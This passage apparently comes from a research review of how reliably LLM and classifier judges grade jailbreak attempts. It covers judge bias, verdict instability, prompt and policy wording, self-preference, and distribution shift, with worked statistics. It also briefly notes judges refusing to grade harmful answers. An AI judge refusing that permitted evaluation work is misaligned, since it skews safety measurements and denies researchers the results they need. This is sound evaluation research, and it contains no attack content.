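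Counting how often a judge uses each label reveals the problem without any human labels. A judge that labels 180 answers evasive and none compliant is worth checking, even if there is no second judge to compare it with. When there are several judges, Bin Safi's rule flags any judge that uses a label at most a third as often as the judge with the second-highest count for that label. The second-highest compliant count in the table is 164, so the threshold is about 55. The rule therefore flags the three small judges but not Llama 3.3 70B, which labeled 67 answers compliant.

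The rule only applies if at least one judge uses the class for at least 10% of the answers, so it gave no result for the Phi-4 set. It also can't detect an error that all the judges share.

The cause seems to be the form of the answers. The prompt told the judges to look at substance, but its definition of "evasive" mentions fiction and general overviews, and some attacks produce harmful answers in those forms. In the first two sets, 41 answers to requests framed as fiction were compliant according to the reference. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labelled none of them as compliant, Llama 3.3 70B labelled 2, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, labelled 37.

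Size alone doesn't explain this. The three small judges are dense models, which use all their 8 or 9 billion parameters for every word. Gpt-oss-20b uses only 3.6 billion at a time, yet on both sets it found slightly more compliance than the larger gpt-oss model. But it writes out its reasoning before the verdict, while the small judges answered with a single word. Bin Safi didn't test whether reasoning would fix the problem in the small judges, or whether a yes-or-no rubric with no evasive class would.

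Small judges can also overcount compliant answers. ALLaM 2, another model with 7 billion parameters, labelled 435 of the 900 Qwen2.5 answers compliant, nearly three times as many as the reference did.

Decisions about the rubric also changed the results. When a request asked how to steal card data, some answers explained how to protect it instead. Counting such answers as evasive rather than as refusals raised Claude Opus 5's non-refusal rate on the Qwen2.5 set by 8.9 points. This and two other decisions that Bin Safi made after the first labelling raised the rate by 16.3 points in total. The ASR rose only from 21.8% to 22.0%, because all three decisions concerned the line between refusing and evading. The source of the requests made a similar difference. Under the reference judge, the non-refusal rate was 58.1% for requests from one benchmark and 42.8% for those from AdvBench, though some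 of that gap may reflect their different mix of subjects.

Bin Safi therefore asks researchers to publish eight things with any jailbreak rate:

- the exact grader, its size, the number of runs per answer and the voting rule
- the number of answers in each class, for every grader
- the full rubric, and how far any revision moved the result
- the rule for answers that neither refuse nor deliver anything harmful
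- the temperature settings of the target model and the grader, and how often the grader contradicts itself
- the source of the requests and how the researchers filtered them
- the size and method of any human labelling, or a statement that there was none
- both the compliance rate and the non-refusal rate.

Most of these take no extra work to report. Bin Safi meets seven of the eight and misses the first only because two companies don't disclose the size of their models.

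### Length and layout

Longer answers fail safety tests more often, but not necessarily because judges are biased against length. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) found in *CAREBench*, a benchmark of child-safety risks, that failing answers were generally longer than passing ones, by both the human labels and the judges' verdicts. A model that complies with a risky request usually writes more than one that declines.

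To detect length bias, researchers have to change an answer's length while keeping its content the same. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did this, the longer wording moved win rates by less than 2.5 points under every judge. In the test with near-identical pairs, the judges that had a preference mostly rated the longer version less safe. Length alone therefore seems to be a minor problem for judges, at least when nobody is padding answers to fool them.

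The evidence on layout is weaker. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software from RAND, an American research institute, that automatically alters answers and checks whether a judge's verdict holds. The researchers used it to test four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) on ten answers from HarmBench and ten from FORTRESS, a benchmark of national-security and public-safety risks. The layout changes added or removed blank lines, extra spaces and indents. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected label, averaged over the judges.

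| Change to the answer | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout only, three versions | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter | – | 72.5% |

The first row is the baseline for the others. On HarmBench the judges matched the expected label on only 68% of unaltered answers, so the new layouts lowered accuracy by roughly 7 to 18 points, and the judges were more accurate on longer answers than on the originals. On FORTRESS the layout changes lowered accuracy less, while paraphrasing lowered it by 26 points and extra length by 18. Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout reduce accuracy more than changes in wording, except on FORTRESS, but ten answers per benchmark are too few to settle that. Accuracy also combines misses with false alarms, so these figures don't show whether a new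 layout would raise or lower an ASR.

### Leniency towards a judge's own family

A judge might score answers too leniently when they come from the same model or another model by the same company, which would make that company's models look safer than they are. The clearest evidence comes from tests where judges rate the quality of answers rather than their safety. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave inflated scores to models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did.

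Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of that effect, so the judges must be responding mostly to the text itself. They may favour wording that is familiar to them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by grouping answers by how predictable the text was to each judge. Some self-preference remained even among the most predictable answers, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

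Self-preference is easy to mismeasure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better. A judge that is lenient with all models can also appear to favour its own family. This confound affects the most direct test in safety grading.

In that test, Keeman and Keeman used models from the same three companies to write the messages and to judge them. Gemini gave its own family's messages 4.14 out of 5, while the other two judges gave them 3.16. The paper reports this difference as a self-preference premium of 0.99. GPT and Claude each scored their own family's messages 0.12 below the other judges. But Gemini was the most lenient judge overall and Claude the strictest. We can use the paper's averages to calculate how each judge treated the other families' messages. The table shows each judge's score minus the other two judges' average.

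| Judge | Own family's messages | Other families' messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.99 | +0.56 | +0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.12 | −0.89 | +0.77 |

By this calculation, Claude favours its own family more than Gemini does, the reverse of what Keeman and Keeman concluded. But even the corrected figures don't clearly show favouritism. Gemini's average score for the other families' messages works out at about 4.8 out of 5, so it could hardly have scored them more leniently. Claude may have looked less strict with its own family's messages because a strict judge would find less to object to in them.

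Other tests in safety grading find little bias toward a judge's own model family, or can't separate it from other causes of error. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) reports that two small open models, SmolLM2 and GLM-4, labelled nearly all their own family's answers to harmful requests as refusals, though a stronger judge disagreed about some of them. Mislabelling answers as refusals makes the attack success rate too low, but the error may not come from family bias, because Bin Safi's small judges made much the same error with other companies' models. One of them, Qwen3 8B, recognised 35% of the compliant answers from Qwen2.5 and 33% of those from Gemma 3, so it shows no sign of favouring its own family.

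*MHSafeEval* (2026) compared two judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on harmful replies from simulated counsellors. The judges agreed on 60% of verdicts on an OpenAI model's replies and 62% on a Google model's, and the paper presents these similar rates as evidence against self-preference. The test is weak because an agreement rate doesn't show which judge was more lenient.

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues used the newest judges in any of these tests (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4). They found no strong pattern of judges favoring models from their own family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro graded alone. Self-preference is therefore well supported for quality ratings, but the evidence for it in safety grading is thin and inconsistent.

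### Languages other than English

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety classifiers on Chinese answers from four large models. Several strong language models supplied the reference labels, and three experts checked a sample. The main test used 35,508 answers to requests the researchers had disguised or reframed, and about 20% of the answers were harmful.

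The seven classifiers caught between 23% and 64% of the harmful answers and flagged between 3% and 69% of the safe ones. Combining each classifier's two error rates gives attack success rates from 7% for WildGuard to 64% for PolyGuard, when the correct figure is 20%. Four of the seven rates are too low and two are too high. The seventh classifier, Qwen3Guard, gives 15% or 24%, depending on whether its "disputed" verdicts count as safe or harmful.

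It's hard to tell how much of this is due to the language. Disguised requests make harmful content harder to spot in any language, and Yang and colleagues didn't grade the same answers in English. On answers to plain Chinese requests, every classifier except PolyGuard disagreed with the reference labels far less often. But only 1% to 3% of those answers were harmful, so a classifier that flagged nothing would also have rarely disagreed with the labels.

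In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a target model faithfully translated a French sentence that praises smoking and dismisses its dangers into Chinese. The reference label for the answer was "harmful", but YuFeng-XGuard, the classifier that caught the most harmful answers overall, did not flag it. Yang and colleagues think the classifier treated the task as routine translation and ignored what the sentence claimed. Many people would not flag the answer either, so the disagreement is partly about what should count as harmful.

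### Larger and newer judges

The apology and storytelling experiments included no models from 2026, so they don't show whether current frontier judges make the same errors. Larger judges still differ in how much harm they report. When Bin Safi left out the three small judges, the highest ASR was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set. On the Qwen2.5 answers, for example, Llama 3.3 70B reported 12.2%, the Gemini reference 16.9%, Claude Opus 5 22.0% and gpt-oss-20b 24.8%. Claude Opus 5 is the only 2026 frontier model among them.

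Human labels suggest that the higher figures are closer to the truth. Volunteers labelled 188 answers from the first two sets, and Bin Safi weighted the results to represent all 1,800. This gave ASRs of 27.1% and 28.2%, higher than those from any of the eight judges on the same answers. As judges, Claude Opus 5 gave 25.4% and 23.2%, and the Gemini reference gave 16.5% and 14.9%.

The samples are small, and the 95% interval around the second human figure runs from 19% to 41%. Some of the gap comes from the volunteers' looser criterion. They counted an answer if it gave the person what they asked for, even briefly, while the judges' prompt required actionable and specific information.

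Keeman and Keeman also found Gemini 2.5 Flash more lenient than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini marked 9.7% of replies to users in crisis as failures, compared with 30.8% for Claude and 26.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. Judged against the psychologist's scores, the models erred in both directions on whether replies avoided encouraging unhealthy dependence. Across about 109 messages, Gemini was on average 0.49 points more lenient than the psychologist, while GPT was 0.64 points stricter and Claude was 0.53 points stricter.

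In another of RAND's tests, the Claude judge was more lenient than the Gemini judge. Dev and colleagues edited records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks so that 16 broke the grading rubric and 16 satisfied it. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 5 of the 16 that broke the rubric and rejected 1 of the 16 that satisfied it. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 2 that broke it and rejected 4 that satisfied it. The samples are small and the versions of both models differ from those in the earlier test, but the results are a reason not to assume that a judge that was lenient in one evaluation will be lenient in the next.

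## How much do verdicts change when the answer does not?

A judge can call the same answer harmful on one run and harmless on the next. Some of these changes are random, and others happen because the tester reworded the judge's instructions or the provider replaced the model. Random changes mostly average out over hundreds of answers, so they usually distort a reported attack success rate (ASR) less than rewording the instructions does.

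### The flip rate

Suppose a judge flags a particular answer as harmful with probability p on each run. Two independent runs disagree if the first flags the answer and the second doesn't, which has probability p(1 − p), or the other way round, which is equally likely. The probability that they disagree is the flip rate:

flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

The flip rate is zero for an answer that the judge always or never flags. It is 18% for an answer the judge flags 90% of the time, and it peaks at 50% for one it flags half the time. The flip rate for a whole test set is the average over its answers, so very different judges can have the same rate. A rate of 5% could mean that every verdict has a small chance of changing, or that the judge flags one answer in ten half the time and never changes its verdict on the rest.

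### Random sampling

A language model picks each word at random from a set of likely candidates, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely word.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested how much temperature affects the consistency of two small OpenAI judges. Each judge picked the better answer in 29 pairs, judging each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of runs that go against the majority verdict. A judge that gives the same verdict in 90% of runs therefore has a flip rate of 10%, although two of its runs would disagree 18% of the time. Temperature 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The task was general quality grading, so these figures may not carry over to safety.

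A minority of the questions produced most of the flips. At temperature 1, the median question had a flip rate of 4% under one judge and 6% under the other, while 8 of the 29 questions exceeded 20% under each. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which makes flips more likely. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so some flips may reflect a bias toward whichever answer came first, which can't affect a judge that grades one answer at a time.

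In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small target models, 20 times each, and had a judge label every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Some of the repeated answers were exactly identical, so any difference between their labels had to come from the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku, judging at its default temperature of 1, labelled the two answers differently in 0.44% of the identical pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B.

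The same judge was therefore about eight times noisier on one model's answers than on the other's. Both figures may understate the noise on ordinary answers, because a target model is probably most likely to repeat an answer word for word when the answer is a short, standard refusal, which is easy to grade.

### Leftover randomness at temperature zero

Even at temperature 0, a judge run through a commercial service isn't fully repeatable. The usual explanation is rounding. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the mix can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. Ayyagari (2026) lists this among the likely causes in *Pinned and Still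 Unstable* but didn't test it.

Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on the same pairs of answers, again to compare their general quality, and measured how often the verdicts changed. On one benchmark, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons. The rate was 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a second benchmark, Sonnet 4.5's rate was 9.7%. These rates use the 2p(1 − p) definition.

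Verdicts again changed mostly on a minority of comparisons. In the first benchmark, Gemini returned the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, pairs of runs disagreed about 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random verdicts.

Flip rates for safety judges span a similar range. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had five judges read records of AI agents' actions and decide whether the agents had broken a written safety policy. With identical prompts at temperature 0, the flip rate ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini. The largest judge, GPT-5.6-sol, had a flip rate of 6.3%. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so an ordinary test set might produce fewer flips.

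Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, ran 12 judges with three prompts each on eight small test sets, mostly about harmful content. Over five runs at temperature 0, agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%. Some of the smaller models were more consistent than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, so using a larger judge doesn't necessarily make verdicts more repeatable.

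### Silent model updates

A provider can replace the model behind a name without telling users, so a tester who requests a model by its general name may get a different judge from one month to the next.

Ayyagari's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 suggests how much such a switch could matter. On one benchmark, the two versions ranked 5 of the 45 pairs of competing models in opposite orders. On another, where the judge scores each answer out of 10, the average score fell from 8.33 to 7.64. Both versions were announced releases, so the comparison only approximates a silent update. It also concerns quality grading.

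The newer judge is stricter, and rerunning it would not reveal this change in bias. A tester can ask for a fixed version, but providers eventually withdraw old ones, as happened to an older Gemini model during Ayyagari's study. A more durable safeguard is to save a set of graded answers and run the judge on them again before each new evaluation. If the rate shifts by more than the usual run-to-run noise, the judge has probably changed.

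### Wording of the prompt

Rewording the judge's prompt can change the measured rate much more than rerunning the same prompt. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. Half asked the judge to assess each claim separately, and half asked for a single overall verdict. Within each half, some prompts gave the judge an expert persona and some didn't. Each of these four designs came in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all 12 prompts, at temperature 0, to grade the same set of answers from six target models to 400 HarmBench requests.

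| Target model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Range, all 12 prompts | Largest range within one design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 points | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 points | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 points | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 points | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 points | 3.6 points |
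| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |

The last column shows a surprising result: for DeepSeek V3, most of the full range appears among prompts of the same design, which differ only in phrasing. The third wording of each design gave the highest rate for almost every model. One of these third wordings called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", where another prompt said "senior AI safety evaluator". Zhang suggests that such phrases make the judge stricter, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of particular words.

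Most of the variation comes from copyright requests, such as asking for the text of a song. They make up 100 of the 400 requests, and the harmful rate on them varied by 39.6 points across the prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall harmful rate ranges from 5.7% to 17.6%, and copyright requests alone can account for about 10 of those 12 points. The choice of prompt should therefore matter much less in a test of weapons or hacking requests than the headline figure of 24 points suggests.

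The models' ranking changed less across prompts than their rates did. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 prompts. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine prompts, a lower one under two, and the same one under the remaining prompt. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt is most accurate. It also used only one judge, and others may be more or less sensitive to the prompt.

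### Wording of the policy

Weng and colleagues varied the safety policy and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. A language model restructured the policy's sentences, swapped words for synonyms, or moved the exceptions into a section at the start, none of which should change its meaning. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if three annotators all agreed that it preserved the policy on six points, including its scope and exceptions. The researchers then subtracted the rate at which verdicts flipped on identical reruns, leaving only the flips that the rewriting caused.

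They also swapped a strict policy for a lenient one that covered the same risks, to check whether the judges used the policy at all. A judge that ignored it would pass the first test easily.

| Judge | Flips on identical reruns | Extra flips after an equivalent rewrite | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
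| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were the most consistent judges on identical reruns, but their verdicts changed the most under rewording. A tester who checks only consistency across reruns would pick one of them and miss this weakness. For the two GPT judges, rewording did not clearly change verdicts more than ordinary noise did.

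Of all the rewrites, moving the policy's exceptions changed the most verdicts for two of the judges, with 9.1% extra verdict flips for DeepSeek and 6.4% for Claude Haiku. The abstract gives 9.1% as the maximum, but the detailed results include 10.4% for Gemini when the sentences were restructured. In one case, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, and the judge's verdict changed when an unrelated exception moved to the front of the policy.

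Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that judges react to meaningless rewrites and real changes in the policy "with comparable strength". The lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, while no equivalent rewrite added more than about 10%. Meaningless rewrites do still change some verdicts, in clear-cut cases as well as ambiguous ones. A judge's sensitivity to them also depends on the policy. GPT-5.4 mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges under the first policy and the most sensitive under a second one, so a tester would need to check the judge with the policy actually in use.

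A looser test varies the wording of the answer while trying to keep its meaning. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on answers that gave advice in areas such as finance, with ten paraphrases of each answer. The judges rated six criteria: refusal, safety, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity. GPT-4o mini gave matching safety verdicts on 98.9% of paraphrases and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 84.8%. But GPT-4o mini called nearly everything safe, so most of its verdicts would match by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.13 for GPT-4o mini and 0.65 for Claude Haiku.

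Consistency also varied by criterion. Alpha was between 0.63 and 0.82 for refusal across all six judges, but never exceeded 0.47 for whether the answer included an explanation. Some paraphrases made the advice more enthusiastic or more cautious, which a careful judge might reasonably treat as a real difference.

### Output format

A program has to extract the verdict from the judge's reply, and sometimes it can't. Ayyagari first asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write an explanation and end with its verdict in plain text. About 24% of the replies had no readable verdict, because the model repeated itself in the explanation until it reached the length limit. Requiring a fixed structure with a verdict field nearly eliminated these failures. Ayyagari had set an unusually low limit on the judge's reasoning, so 24% isn't typical.

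How a study counts missing verdicts can change its results considerably. In Weng and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash often returned malformed output after a policy rewrite. The 7.6% flip rate in the table excludes those cases, and counting them all as flips raises it to 26.6%. Zhang discarded 4.6% of verdicts as unreadable. In a test with that failure rate, counting all the missing verdicts as harmful instead of harmless would raise the ASR by 4.6 points.

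Judges' failures to grade answers aren't random either. Biskupski and Kleber found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to grade harmful material, and they had to drop three OpenAI reasoning models because content filters blocked the test answers. If the worst answers are the most likely to go ungraded, leaving them out makes the target model look safer than it is. Biskupski and Kleber also found that judges, especially smaller ones, were slightly less accurate on average when asked for the verdict before the explanation.

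### What the noise does to an attack success rate

If a judge grades 400 answers, flags each of 40 on half its runs, and gives each of the other 360 the same verdict every time, its flip rate is 40/400 × 50%, or 5%. That is about the rate Ayyagari measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each of the 40 uncertain answers adds p(1 − p) = 0.25 to the variance of the number flagged, so the total variance is 10. The standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2 answers, which is 0.8 points of ASR. Averaging five independent runs divides this by √5, leaving 0.35 points. In general, for a flip rate f and N answers,

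standard deviation of the ASR = √(f / 2N)

With 400 answers, the two flip rates that Larsen measured would give about 0.2 and 0.7 points.

Averaging repeated runs does not reduce bias. If the judge also overstates the ASR by five points, averaging five runs instead of using one lowers the typical error only from 5.06 points to 5.01 and requires 1,600 extra verdicts.

Real repeat tests also find that totals are stable. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark of conversations that include images, had its judge score the same outputs three times. The average scores varied very little between runs, far less than between models. In Ayyagari's study, no model's overall result against the reference model switched between a win and a loss across the ten runs, under any of the four judges.

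### The target model and the choice of requests

The target model also adds randomness, which regrading saved answers can't measure. In Larsen's study, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label over the 20 attempts, depending on the target model. This rate is a third meaning of "flip rate", and it grows with the number of attempts, so it can't be compared directly with the judge's 0.44% and 3.61%. It also includes the judge's noise. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5's label changed on 81 requests, and in at least 9 of them all five answers were identical, so the change came from the judge alone.

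A tester can measure the target model's randomness only by generating new answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) defines an unsafe rate as an average over several independently generated answers to each request. However, its audit of released models used only one answer per request, so it could not measure this randomness.

The choice of requests often matters more than either. Suppose the judge in the 400-answer example always flags another 40 answers, so the expected ASR is 15%. If the 400 requests are a random sample from a much larger pool, the ASR would vary between samples with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, even with a perfectly repeatable judge. Adding the judge's 0.8 points raises the total only to 1.8, because independent errors add as squares. Money for more verdicts would therefore be better spent on new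 requests than on judging the same answers again.

Ayyagari's results fit this. Ten models on a leaderboard form nine neighbouring pairs. One benchmark had too few questions to separate the models in five to seven of those pairs, and the judge's noise added at most one more inseparable pair.

### When to grade more than once

Repeated grading helps most when a decision rests on a single answer, such as when a tester wants to report a specific failure to a developer. In Yagubyan's experiment, one run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. It took about 3 runs to reach 90% agreement and 11 to reach 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, even 50 runs weren't enough for 95%. If the runs keep splitting evenly on an answer, it is a borderline case and a person should read it.

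Judge noise can also make close comparisons unreliable. If it gives each of two target models' scores a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Chance could easily produce a one-point gap, but not a ten-point one. Ayyagari found this kind of instability among closely matched models. On one benchmark, the three models that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked highest differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

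Noise does the most harm when an attack makes many tries and keeps the best one, because the selection turns noise into bias. Suppose a judge flags each harmless answer by chance on 0.5% of runs. In an average over single answers, this adds at most half a percentage point to the attack success rate. But if an attack tries a request 100 times and one flagged answer counts as a success, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%, even when all 100 answers are harmless. Regrading the flagged answer takes little compute and removes most of these false successes, but it doesn't help if the judge flags that answer every time.

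Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested a strict version of this check with two sizes of Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier as graders. An attack on a request counted as a success only if the grader returned "harmful" ten times out of ten. At grader temperature 0, this rule gave the same attack success rate as a single verdict, and at temperature 1 the rates were 15 to 54 percentage points lower than at temperature 0. The test set had only ten requests, so in a single run of an attack, one changed verdict could move the rate by ten points.

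Monteuuis and colleagues take the drop as evidence that single verdicts inflate the ASR, but some of it must come from requiring all ten verdicts to be positive. An answer that the grader flags 90% of the time would be flagged all ten times only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and many such answers may be harmful. Requiring a majority of the ten verdicts would keep nearly all of those answers and still reject the ones flagged by chance.

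## Why do judges do worse on attacked models than in their own tests?

Developers test a grader on one set of labelled answers, and other researchers then use it on different models under different attacks. If the new answers are harder to classify, the grader makes more mistakes than its published accuracy suggests. For example, the HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 93% of answers in its developers' test, but on 78% in *JailbreakBench* (2024), another benchmark of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a human-labelled audit of graders on attacked models, found that the classifier's accuracy on one group of answers was 45%, slightly worse than guessing.

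Distribution shift is a difference between the answers developers test a grader on and the answers researchers use it to grade. It can greatly change both the grader's sensitivity and its specificity.

### The attack, the target model and the subject

*A Coin Flip for Safety* names three sources of shift: the attack, the target model and the subject of the request.

An attack can change what an answer looks like as well as whether the model refuses. Some attacks may make the target model more likely to produce invented or meaningless text, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that common judges count some of this text as success. In one study they discuss, the grader flagged answers containing only technical markers, such as the end-of-text marker, and the researchers had to filter these out. Attacks can also be too new to appear in the labelled answers used to test a judge. The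 human-labelled answers behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* include none from two of the benchmark's attacks, so its published error rates don't cover those attacks.

Target models differ in how they refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a report that a rule-based grader and a GPT-4 judge both often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer as harmful, a mistake that was rare on other models. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks over several turns of conversation, compared Llama Guard's judgments with people's on five target models. Llama Guard and people agreed on 93% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, with a kappa of 0.83. On Qwen3 8B they agreed on 79%, with a kappa of only 0.12, although an uneven mix of harmful and harmless answers may explain part of the drop in kappa.

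A judge's accuracy depends partly on the subject, because explicit violence is usually easy to recognise but propaganda can be subtle. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones also lead to errors. *JailbreakBench* added 100 of these to its test of graders, and the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged many of the answers as harmful. Its false positive rate on the whole test was 26.8%. The attacks alone can't explain the classifier's fall from 93% to 78%, because the HarmBench team's own test already used answers from attacked models.

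Part of that fall may come from inflated test results rather than from shift, because a grader's measured accuracy is likely to be too high on answers that helped to shape it. Mazeika and colleagues labelled about 600 answers and adjusted a GPT-4 prompt until it matched those labels well. They then used GPT-4's verdicts to train the classifier, and reported its accuracy on the same labelled answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an extreme case from outside safety grading. Developers tuned a judge's prompt on 15 software projects until it agreed with people 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 it agreed 51.9% of the time.

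### An audit with 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four target models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B) on 100 requests from HarmBench. It used five attack methods, the simplest of which was to send the unaltered request repeatedly. A trained version of the StrongREJECT grader scored every answer from 0 to 1, and only answers that scored above 0.5 went on to human labelling.

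The researchers labelled 2,370 of these answers themselves and obtained another 4,272 labels through Labelbox, a data-labelling company. Labellers rated each answer from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They judged whether the target model was trying to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still be rated harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the Labelbox assignments and agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether an answer was harmful.

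The audit compared the labels with the verdicts of four graders: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. All four are specialised safety models, though the paper calls them "LLM judges". The audit didn't test a general-purpose frontier model with a grading prompt, so its figures don't apply directly to judges such as Claude or GPT-5.

For the main comparison, the team kept 2,746 answers, half of them harmful for each pair of attack and target model, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the graders' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

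A badly chosen cutoff could produce results like these even if the underlying scores were good. To rule this out, the team calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the chance that a grader gives a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect grader and 0.5 for one that guesses. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers, JailJudge's AUROC ran from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so moving its cutoff would have helped little.

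The AUROC of 0.48 is indistinguishable from chance, although the paper describes it as worse than random guessing. The balanced set has about 137 answers for each pair of attack and target model, which gives an AUROC near 0.5 a standard error of about 0.05.

### Hard cases and everyday accuracy

The paper's claim that judges perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" holds for the answers in the audit, but the way the team selected those answers made them unusually hard to judge. The StrongREJECT grader had already wrongly marked every harmless answer in the set as harmful. The labellers never saw the obvious refusals, which almost any grader gets right. The team left these out because one of the attacks makes up to 10,000 tries per request, and labelling the refusals would have used up the budget.

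A hypothetical example shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful. One grader flags all 100, along with 400 harmless ones. A second grader grades 55% of those 500 answers correctly and 99% of the other 9,500. An audit of only the flagged answers would put the second grader's accuracy at 55%, but its accuracy over all 10,000 answers is 96.8%.

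A grader with high overall accuracy can still misestimate the attack success rate (ASR). If the 55% accuracy applies equally to harmful and harmless answers, the second grader flags 55 of the 100 harmful answers, 180 of the 400 harmless answers that fooled the first grader, and 95 of the remaining 9,500. Those 330 flags give an ASR of 3.3%, when the true rate is 1%.

The audit's results suggest that selection matters at least as much as the attacks. The HarmBench classifier's 45% was for some of Llama 3.1 8B's hardest answers to grade. An attack can't have distorted these answers, because the requests were unaltered.

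Graders also did far better on answers that hadn't been filtered this way. The same HarmBench classifier was right on 97.4% of the 1,040 answers that Wan and colleagues labelled, all of them from attacked models. On the 112 answers where their eight graders disagreed, its accuracy was between 77% and 82% (the published counts don't allow a more exact figure). Restricting the test to disputed answers therefore lowers the same grader's accuracy by at least 15 points. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) checked graders against its authors' labels in two samples of outputs. The HarmBench classifier was right on 82% of the first sample and 90% of the second, and a GPT-4 judge on 81% and 85%.

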